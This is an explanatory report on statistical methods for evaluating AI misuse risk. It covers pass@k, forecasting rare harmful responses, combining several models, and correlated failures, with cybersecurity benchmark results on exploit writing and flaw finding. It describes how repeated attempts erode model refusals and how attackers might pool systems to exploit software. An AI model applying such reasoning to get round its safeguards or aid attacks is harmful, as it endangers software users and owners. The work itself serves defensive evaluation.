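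To conclude with 95% confidence that an actor with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator must show that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.05%. That takes roughly 5,840 failures in a row. In general, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many attempts as the actor has. Showing only that the actor is more likely to fail than to succeed takes a little over four times as many attempts as the actor has, but even this may be too expensive for an attack that takes hours of computing per attempt.

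Tasks with many steps are especially likely to have success rates too low for a short test to detect. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about 0.1%, so the model needs around 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. A test of thirty attempts would nearly always record no successes.

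The same reasoning limits what Epoch AI's check of ten problems can show. The ten were drawn from the 125 that no model had solved in any run. If GPT-5 could have solved 31 of those 125 with a hundred more attempts, a random ten would still have missed all 31 about 5% of the time. The check alone therefore doesn't rule out a gain of another 11 percentage points. The shrinking gains in the table are better evidence for the plateau, because they make an increase that large unlikely.

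### Predicting pass@k from small samples

Extrapolating to a larger k is hard because large differences can be undetectable in small samples. Suppose half the tasks in each of two benchmarks are easy. The remaining tasks are impossible in the first benchmark and have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt in the second. The two pass@10 scores differ by half a percentage point, but the pass@1,000 scores differ by 32 points.

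The usual way to extrapolate is to calculate pass@k for the values of k that the data allow, plot the logarithms and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* explains why the resulting predictions are often wrong. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally reliable, but they all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of a curve may also have a different slope from the later part. In tests, the method sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

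The alternative, which Tironi and colleagues use, is to estimate how p varies across tasks and calculate pass@k from that. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting observed success rates into bins and fitting a curve to them. In simulations with a known answer, their error in the power law's exponent was about a tenth of that of the straight-line method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a later paper by an overlapping team, found that the binning made predictions for large k too low and replaced it with a beta-binomial model. This model assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and is fitted by choosing the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely.

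The same work recommends spending most of the attempts on the hardest tasks. Knowing whether p is 25% or 75% barely helps predict pass@1,000, because the system will solve the task either way. The procedure therefore always attempts the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. The team tested the combined method on existing records with 10,000 attempts per problem, using a small part of each record to predict the rest. Across the models and datasets, it predicted more accurately than either earlier method. Similar statistics apply to how often models stop refusing when someone repeats a request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with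 12 for a simpler method.

For misuse evaluations, the main weakness of the beta-binomial model is that it gives every task some chance of success, so its predictions approach 100% for a large enough k even when some tasks are impossible. That error at least overstates the danger. The model also assumes that attempts at a task are independent, which leaves out actors who change their approach after each failure. Even 10,000 attempts per problem can't measure a chance of success much below one in 10,000, so nobody has checked the predictions for tasks that hard.

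### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

AI companies face a larger version of this problem. They may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict harmful responses that are too rare to appear in the test. It starts from the fact that each request has its own chance of producing a harmful response, which may be tiny but not zero. The overall risk depends mostly on the few requests with the highest chances.

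The method estimates this chance for every request in the test and keeps the ten highest values. It then uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare events such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, if q is the highest chance among n requests, −log(−log q) increases linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten values and extend it to larger n.

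Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest chance of success for any single request is one in a million among 100 requests and one in ten thousand among 1,000, so none of these requests would look worrying. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent has changed by a factor of two-thirds. The method applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in requests, which gives a forecast of about 0.2% for 10,000 requests, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

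To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest chance of success among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

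In most of these tests, a "harmful response" was one particular sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability without generating any text. In a smaller test, they sampled responses and looked for a key term, and the method correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the highest chance would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues point out several ways the forecasts can fail. With only ten values, a forecast can change a lot depending on which requests are in the test, and a small test may not reach the extreme part of the distribution. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, which isn't true when someone studies the model's refusals and rewrites each request in response. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of requests, while a popular model receives billions.

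For a ten-hour cyberattack by an AI agent, evaluators cannot calculate the probability of success directly from the model, so they have to estimate it by running the attack repeatedly. With thirty runs per target, most of the small probabilities that the method needs would be estimated as zero.

### Lucky guesses

All of these methods count every success equally, however the system reached it. When a question has few possible answers, guessing can produce a high pass@k if k is large. A system that picks at random on four-option questions has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@10 of 94% and a pass@20 of 99.7%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a pass@1,000 of 63%. FrontierMath largely avoids this problem because its answers are typically very large numbers or complicated expressions.

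To check for guessing in their own results, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school-level mathematics problems and found it sound in 96. Even on problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 answers, and three of the other four were to a problem whose answer key was wrong. So the model mostly got correct answers by solving the problems, though it did not do so reliably.

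Unreliable tests can also let faulty programs pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. A faulty program that passes such a test one time in fifty will probably pass at least once in 250 attempts, and the problem then counts as solved.

Whether a lucky success matters for misuse depends on the task. A guessed password opens an account as well as a stolen one does, but someone who gives four different answers to a multiple-choice question about a virus still doesn't know which one is right. Evaluators should therefore compare pass@k with the score that random guessing would reach in k attempts. On four-option questions, guessing reaches about 94% in ten attempts. That leaves only six percentage points in which to see any real ability, so pass@1 is the better measure for such tests.

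## Success by at least one of several systems

Pass@k describes an actor who runs the same system repeatedly. An actor with access to several systems can try a task on each of them and needs only one to succeed. Union coverage measures what such an actor could do. It is the share of tasks that at least one of the systems solves, and it depends on how many attempts each system gets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three systems each make one attempt at ten tasks.

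| Tasks | System A | System B | System C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3–5 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| 7 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8–10 | – | – | – | – |
| Share solved | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

The share of tasks solved by at least one system is 70%, ten points above the best single score. System B solves half the tasks, but System A solves all of those too, so an actor who already has A gains nothing from B. System C has the lowest score but adds a task to the total, because only it solves task 7. Evaluators therefore need each system's result on every task, since the three scores alone are consistent with a combined share anywhere from 60% to 100%.

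If the systems' failures were unrelated, an evaluator could calculate the union from the scores s₁ to sₘ:

1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₘ).

In the example this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 86%, and leaves 14% of tasks unsolved instead of the actual 30%. The formula ignores differences in difficulty, and a task that defeats one system is often hard for the others too. As with pass@k, the evaluator has to do the calculation for each task and then average. If p₁ to pₘ are the systems' chances of solving a particular task in one attempt, the chance that at least one of them succeeds within k attempts each is

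1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × … × (1 − pₘ)^k.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, average this formula over tasks to estimate what a pool of models could achieve with a perfect verifier. The algebra for trying several systems on one target is the same as for a gang that tries one system on several companies.

### Eight agents and 265 security flaws

The results of the two calculations can differ greatly on real tasks. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduced SecPRBench, a set of 265 past code changes that each added a security flaw to widely used software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. An agent reviews the change and the surrounding code, with no hint about the flaw, and reports any problems it suspects. A language model grades the reports and credits only those that explain the flaw's root cause.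 The benchmark is meant for defenders, but an attacker could use the same agents on the same public code.

Eight agents made one attempt at each task. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5% of the flaws, and the strongest, Grok 4.6, found 78.1%. All eight together found 242 flaws, or 91.3%. The last column below multiplies the agents' miss rates, as if their failures were independent.

| Pool | Found by at least one | Missed by all | Expected misses if independent |
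|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 207 | 58 | 58 |
| With GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 238 | 27 | 3.5 |
| With Claude Opus 5.5 as well | 241 | 24 | 0.9 |
| All eight agents | 242 | 23 | 0.05 |

GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 31 flaws that Grok missed. Opus added three more, and the other four agents added only one between them. If the agents' misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be about 0.05. The actual number was 23, more than 400 times as many.

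Some of the agents add little because a stronger agent finds nearly everything they do. GPT-5.6 sol scores 56% on its own, but it found only four flaws that its successor, GPT-6 sol, missed, so an actor who already has GPT-6 sol would gain only those four by also using GPT-5.6 sol. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed.

Yang and colleagues give four possible explanations for the 23 common misses. The flaws may be unusually hard to find, the reference explanations may require details that few reports include, the judge may make the same mistake about every agent, or the models may share blind spots because they learned from similar data. The results don't show which of these apply. Difficulty probably plays some part, since 13 of the 23 were logic errors, and the agents found only about half of all logic errors on average, compared with 73% of memory-safety flaws. For nearly all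 of the 23, at least four agents did report a problem, but not the actual flaw.

Anthropic's Defending Code harness, a different scaffold running the same Opus 5.5 model, completed 22 of the 23 tasks and found six of these flaws. So for at least those six, a correct explanation was possible and the judge could recognise it. But each successful report listed 14 to 32 suspected problems, which gave the judge more chances to find a match and would give a human reader much more to check.

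### Why independently written programs fail together

Software engineers encountered correlated failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

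Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. After supporters of N-version programming objected to the work, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were independent. Several versions can still be better than one even when their failures overlap.

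A mathematical explanation already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, described how likely programmers are to make mistakes that cause their programs to fail together. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

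chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so differences in difficulty alone make the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers work separately. Suppose θ is 10% on half the inputs and 90% on the other half. The average is 50%, so independence predicts that both programs fail on 25% of inputs. The variance adds 16 percentage points, so both actually fail on 41%.

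Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input can then be hard for method A and easy for method B, and the variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two kinds of difficulty rise and fall together:

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance.

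If method B finds the opposite half of the inputs hard, the covariance is minus 16 points and both programs fail on only 9% of inputs. In theory, then, programs written with diverse methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the quantities in the model are difficult to estimate, so the model is mostly a way of thinking about the problem. Measuring θ for human programmers would mean hiring many teams to write the same program, but it is much easier for AI systems because an evaluator can run each system on each task as often as the budget allows.

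The same formulas apply to misuse evaluations if tasks replace inputs and attempts replace programs. Two attempts by one system correspond to Eckhardt and Lee's model, and one attempt by each of two systems corresponds to Littlewood and Miller's. Switching to another system helps an actor most when the two systems tend to fail on different tasks.

### Correlated failures among language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the model, the scaffold and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the same 200-case screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification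 needed the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the scaffold often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Failures of different models still overlap less than failures of copies of one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting across different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. These percentages don't carry over directly to success by at least one system, because a correct answer can lose a vote.

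Knowing which companies made a set of models is a poor guide to how different the models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These results measure how similar the mistakes are when both models fail, while union coverage depends on how often both fail. Still, they suggest that a pool of the best models from several companies may be less varied than it looks.

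Complete figures on every pair of systems aren't enough to calculate the union of three or more. Suppose three systems each fail on half the tasks, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as independence predicts. The union is 75% if all three fail on a quarter of the tasks and exactly one fails on each of the rest, but 100% if none fails on a quarter of the tasks and exactly two fail on each of the rest.

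*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures how much it matters. The best single model solved 83.6% of 330 competition mathematics problems, and at least one of the 67 models tested solved 94.8%, leaving 17 problems (5.2%) that every model failed. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of language models predicted that every one would fail on only 2.3% of problems. The exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the prediction became worse as more language models were added.

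Chen explains this with a simple model in which a share π of tasks defeats every system, and each of the m systems fails on the other tasks independently with probability α. The share that no system solves is then

π + (1 − π) × α^m.

If π is 5% and α is 20%, three systems leave 5.8% of tasks unsolved and ten leave almost exactly 5%. The unsolved share on SecPRBench levels off in a similar way, at around 9%. This floor applies only to the systems in the pool, though. The six flaws found with the Defending Code harness show that a new scaffold can lower it without a new model.

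### Different systems or just more attempts?

Part of any union's advantage comes from the extra attempts. Suppose an actor runs five identical copies of a system that has a 20% chance of solving any given task. The union's success rate is 67%, even though no copy can do anything the others can't. Five attempts by a single copy would give the same rate. To measure what the variety of systems contributes, evaluators have to compare ten systems run once each with one system run ten times.

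If ten systems each attempt a task once, the probability that at least one succeeds is at least as high as the average of their pass@10 scores. With two systems that fail with probabilities a and b, one attempt by each will both fail with probability ab, while two attempts by the same system will both fail with probability a² or b². The average of a² and b² is never less than ab, and the same reasoning works for ten systems.

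The share of tasks solved by at least one of several systems can be lower than the best system's pass@10. If system A has a 50% chance on every task and system B has a 10% chance, one attempt by each solves 55% of tasks, while two attempts by A solve 75%. An actor who knows which system is best may do better to keep running it, so the pool should be compared with its best system. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) found a similar pattern in the range of ideas that models produce on creative tasks. When ten setups shared a fixed number of outputs, they covered a wider range than the average single setup on all three tasks, but a wider range than the best setup on only one.

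SecPRBench can't show whether running several agents finds more security flaws than running one agent repeatedly, because each agent had only one attempt. GPT-6 sol found 76% of the flaws. If it had a 76% chance of finding any given flaw on each run, a second run would raise its total to 94%, more than all eight agents found together. If it always finds the same flaws, a second run would add nothing. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

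Matching the number of attempts can also be unfair when prices differ. Yang and colleagues estimate that one scan cost $0.02 with GPT-6 luna and $4.99 with GLM 5.3. Running all eight agents cost about $14 per code change, enough for 23 runs of GPT-6 sol. An actor with a fixed budget would want to know what those 23 runs could find, so evaluators should compare pools at equal cost as well as equal numbers of attempts.

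Experiments with repeated runs suggest that the benefit of using several systems depends on how much they differ. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five versions of one model that differed only in their random seed, and gave each version 16 attempts at each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a version succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version.

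To see how much of this was luck, they randomly split the 80 results for each problem into five groups of 16. These groups had no special strengths, yet choosing the best one for each problem still produced an average gain of 9.6 points. When they chose the versions using half of the attempts and scored them on the other half, the gain was 2.0 points. The test would often miss a real difference of around five points, so the versions may have had small strengths of their own. Heavier training on two different sets of problems did produce specialists, and pairing them produced a gain of 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from chance.

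Models from different developers differ more clearly in their strengths. Chen found that errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and choosing the best model for each question would have given 88.8% after a correction for luck. The gain was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer, rising from 40.8% to 49.0%. A second developer's model is therefore likely to help an actor succeed at some tasks where retrying the first would fail, while a slightly retrained copy may offer little more than extra attempts.

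### How a union can come out too high

The union counts a task as solved if any attempt by any system is graded a success, so a single wrongly accepted attempt can inflate the result. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and eight systems each make ten attempts at an impossible task, the task has a 55% chance of counting as solved. Wrongly rejecting a success has much less effect, because it lowers the union only if no other attempt at that task gets credit.

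The judge in SecPRBench usually agreed with a second language model, but they differed on 67 verdicts. Yang and colleagues checked 25 of these by hand and agreed with the main judge in 21. In the other four, the main judge had been too lenient, for instance by filling in a step missing from the agent's argument. If only one agent gets credit for a flaw, a single lenient verdict is enough to add that flaw to the union. Evaluators can check flaws credited to only one agent first, since a wrong verdict matters less when several agents found the same flaw.

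Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate the share of questions that at least one system answers correctly, just as they inflate pass@k, even when the grading is perfect. Chen found that each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

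As with repeated attempts, the actor must also be able to tell which result is right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that a high union shows only that correct answers exist somewhere in the pool. Chen trained several programs to predict which model would answer each question correctly, and they captured almost none of the available gain. An attacker who can test every exploit on a copy of the target doesn't need such a prediction. Someone reading all eight agents' reports in SecPRBench would have about 20 suspected problems to check for each code change, many of them duplicates or unrelated to the flaw. The union of 91.3% applies to that person only if they can check those problems.

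Choosing the pool of systems after seeing the results also inflates the measured success rate. Suppose a system leaves ten tasks unsolved, and an evaluator tries twenty possible partners that each have a 10% chance of solving each of those tasks. Each partner would add one task on average, but the best of the twenty would add about three. An evaluator who reports only that pair makes combining the systems look about three times as useful as it would be on a fresh run. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the pool before the test, or by choosing it on one set of runs and measuring its combined success on another.

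Choosing the best system separately for each task has the same effect on a larger scale. Fowler and colleagues found that it inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%, even with ten runs per model. Under simplifying assumptions, the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. When *VidRouteBench* (2026), a test of video-generation systems, chose the best setup for each request on one run and scored it on another, only 47% of the apparent gain remained.

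This error does not affect the share of tasks solved by at least one agent in a pool that the evaluator fixed in advance. If eight agents each attempt a task once and at least one succeeds, an actor who made the same eight attempts would also have succeeded. The mistake is to treat that share as the success rate of someone who picks one agent per task and runs it once.

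## Whether many weak systems match one strong system

Someone without access to the best model may still have several weaker ones and enough money to run each many times. If those models together could do everything the best model can, denying that person the best model would prevent little misuse. So far, weaker systems have come close to stronger ones, and sometimes beaten them, at finding and repairing software flaws, but they have done much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack.

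A system is "weak" here if it has a lower pass@1 than another system on the same tasks. Several of the weak systems below were among the best available a few months earlier.

### Turning known flaws into attacks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the system received a description and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to write an exploit that runs code without permission and fetches a flag. A second AI agent checked that the exploit used the intended flaw. Each system made one attempt per task with the target's standard defences switched off, then retried its solved tasks with the defences on.

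| Model | Tasks solved | Still solved with defences on | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 |

The five weaker systems together solved 61 tasks, 39% as many as Mythos solved alone. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 61. Running all five cost about $66 per task, nearly twice as much as one attempt by GPT-5.5, which solved twice as many tasks. When the defences were turned back on, four of the five solved none.

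The weaker systems also added very little to the stronger ones. Mythos and GPT-5.5 together solved 186 tasks, including 91 that both solved, and the other five systems raised the total to 190. The two stronger systems added more to each other. For example, GPT-5.5 solved 29 tasks that Mythos did not.

These figures exclude exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one, although an attacker may not care which flaw gets them in. If every captured flag counts, Mythos succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. The five weaker systems captured 139 flags in total, so even if each came from a different task, their combined total would have been well below that of either leader.

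Wang and colleagues also ran Mythos and one weaker system, Opus 4.6, with a longer limit of six hours. The extra time barely helped Opus 4.6, which reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos was still solving new tasks well after two hours. These runs raised the total for all systems from 190 to 239 tasks. Most of the 49 extra tasks must have come from Mythos, because Opus 4.6 solved so few.

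A longer run differs from repeated attempts, though, because the system continues from its own earlier work, including its mistakes. Opus 4.6 might have solved more tasks in twelve separate half-hour attempts than in one six-hour attempt, but ExploitGym did not test this. Some failures also had little to do with ability. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the usual safety filters were off. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. With more effort put into elicitation, this pool would probably solve more than 61 tasks.

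A smaller test that allowed several attempts showed an even larger gap. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8 and checks each exploit automatically. Each model made three attempts per flaw with the basic prompts and three more with extra prompts about how to use its budget. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the same scaffold, so the combined score of all the others would have been zero. One other model succeeded on two flaws with a private scaffold.

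Six attempts per flaw are too few to rule out success by an actor who keeps trying. A model that fails all 246 attempts could still have an average chance of success of about 1.2% per attempt. If it had that chance on every flaw, a hundred attempts at any one flaw would give it a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Repairing flaws

Cheap systems do much better in a test of defensive work. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven AI agents could find and repair new security flaws inserted into real open-source programs. The agents were told what kind of attacker to expect but not the nature, location or number of the flaws. A fixed test script then checked whether known exploits had stopped working and whether the software still did its job. Each agent made four independent attempts at each of 250 tasks, with an hour per attempt.

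| Model | pass@1 | Cost of one attempt | pass@4 | Cost of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | $1.85 | 79.2% | $7.40 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | $2.73 | 78.8% | $10.92 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | $3.70 | 77.2% | $14.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | $3.87 | 72.8% | $15.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | $0.04 | 73.6% | $0.16 |

Four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 73.6% of the tasks for about $0.16 per task. One attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.1% for $1.85 per task, nearly twelve times the price. DeepSeek's four attempts also did slightly better than four by GPT-6 Astra, which cost almost a hundred times as much.

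DeepSeek gained so much from retrying because it was inconsistent. It completed 92 tasks on every attempt and another 92 on only some attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 138 every time and only 44 some of the time, so it had less to gain. With four attempts each, Opus 5.5 still completed more tasks than DeepSeek, 198 to 184. But four Opus attempts cost as much as 185 DeepSeek attempts, and DeepSeek would need to complete only 15 of its 66 remaining tasks to overtake Opus. No agent had more than four attempts, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek could do this.

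The three leading agents together completed 226 tasks, and all eleven together completed 230. As in ExploitGym, the weaker systems added only four tasks to the leaders' total. The weaker systems in ExploitGym could do little by themselves, whereas here DeepSeek alone could do most of what the best agent did, and the leaders had left only 24 tasks to complete. A system's small addition to a strong pool therefore doesn't show that it would be a poor substitute for that pool.

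The price comparison works only for someone who can tell which of DeepSeek's four repairs is correct. The researchers could, because they had inserted the flaws and written exploits for them. A company that doesn't know what is wrong with its software can't test repairs this way. If it picks one of the four at random, its success rate is 57.6%, which is worse than a single attempt by Opus. Checking by hand would also use up the saving, because the four DeepSeek attempts are only $1.69 cheaper than one Opus attempt and produce three more repairs to check. The saving is gone if each extra check costs more than about 56 cents.

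Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that a repair that blocks one known exploit may leave others open, so exploits are easier to check than repairs. But the ExploitGym results suggest that in early 2026 cheap models rarely had a reasonable chance of writing a working exploit.

### Pools of older models against one newer model

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test by an overlapping team, shows how quickly a newer model can overtake a whole pool. An agent reads the description of a known flaw and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This is easier than writing a full exploit, because the input only has to cause a crash. Each system made one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks.

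Eleven models in the same scaffold together solved 27.2% of the tasks, while the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9%. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 scored similarly in each of four scaffolds, and the four together solved 18.4%, nearly twice as much as the best of them. So four attempts with a weaker model in different scaffolds about equalled one attempt with the strongest model. As with SecPRBench, there were no repeated runs to show how much of the gain came simply from making more attempts.

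The pool's lead over any single model did not last. A web page also titled *CyberGym* lists single-attempt success rates for later Claude models of 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. With one attempt per task, Opus 4.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as all eleven earlier models combined. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, most of which ran without extended reasoning to save money. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's success rate from 7.7% to 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. But even large gains of this kind would have left the old pool far behind Mythos Preview.

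Evaluators can also compare pools by how much money they take. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a project of Anthropic's Fellows programme and the research-training programme MATS. It covers 405 smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, all of which attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to find the flaw and write a script that takes the money on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The script succeeds if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. A thief could run the same check before attacking the real contract, and so could verify an attack as well as the evaluator can.

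Together, ten models with eight attempts each per contract exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%. Some of the models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts, so the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs are a fairer test. The ten models exploited 19 of these. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 accounted for all 19, and the seven weaker models added no others, even with a combined 56 attempts per contract.

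Counting contracts also hides part of the gap between models. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other places with the same flaw. The two results count equally in union coverage. Two contracts made up 92% of the total value in the fairer test, so a pool could exploit most contracts and still miss most of the money, or the reverse.

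Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 12 newer thefts and Anthropic's own models, again allowing eight attempts each. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, worth $35 million, and the next-best model took about $20 million. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit one of the 12, so pooling the other models' results would not have closed the gap, though it would have narrowed it much more than in the browser-exploit test.

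### Adding a conventional scanner

A pool can also contain ordinary software. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, compared AI reviewers with Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that traces how data moves through a program. The test had 108 flaws in 20 web applications. For most flaws, a report counted only if it identified, to within two lines, both where an attacker's input enters and where it does damage. Each system ran once.

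The scanner Snyk Code found 89 flaws, and the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, found 85. Together they found 101, as many as all seven comparable systems combined. The best pair of AI systems found 89, the same as the scanner alone. The scanner finished all 20 applications in eight minutes, while the AI systems took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. For this job, adding a fast tool of a different kind uncovered more flaws than adding a second or third AI model.

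The researchers all work for Snyk and chose the flaws themselves, so a neutral test might be less favourable to the scanner. Their follow-up makes the scanner's contribution look smaller, because much of the apparent difference in ability came from Claude Code's built-in review instructions. These tell the model to leave out one type of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. When Tal and colleagues replaced them with a general prompt on 19 of the applications, Opus 5 found 93 of 105 flaws and the scanner found 87. Adding the second tool to the better one gained only five flaws, compared with 12 in the main test.

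The scanner gave identical results in three runs, so retrying it adds nothing. Combining it with Opus 5 also means more checking, because together they produced 539 reports for their 101 matches. Many of the other reports may describe real problems of kinds the test did not score.

### Do different models find different flaws?

If models find very different flaws, someone using several weak models might find more flaws in total than someone using one strong model. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the security company Echo, which had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by only one model.

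The cheapest search, with GLM-5.3, cost $22 and found flaws that the $303 search with Mythos missed, though Mythos found the most flaws overall. Echo concluded that a defender who relies on one model may never find the flaw that an attacker finds with another. The warning is reasonable, but Echo sells security products, and running only one search per model exaggerates how much the models differ.

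Identical models could have produced almost exactly the same result as Echo's. If one model ran three times on software with about 300 flaws, and each run had a 16% chance of finding any given flaw, the three runs would find about 121 flaws in all. On average, 101 of these would turn up in only one run, 19 in two runs, and one in all three. Only repeated runs of each model could show whether the models' strengths differ.

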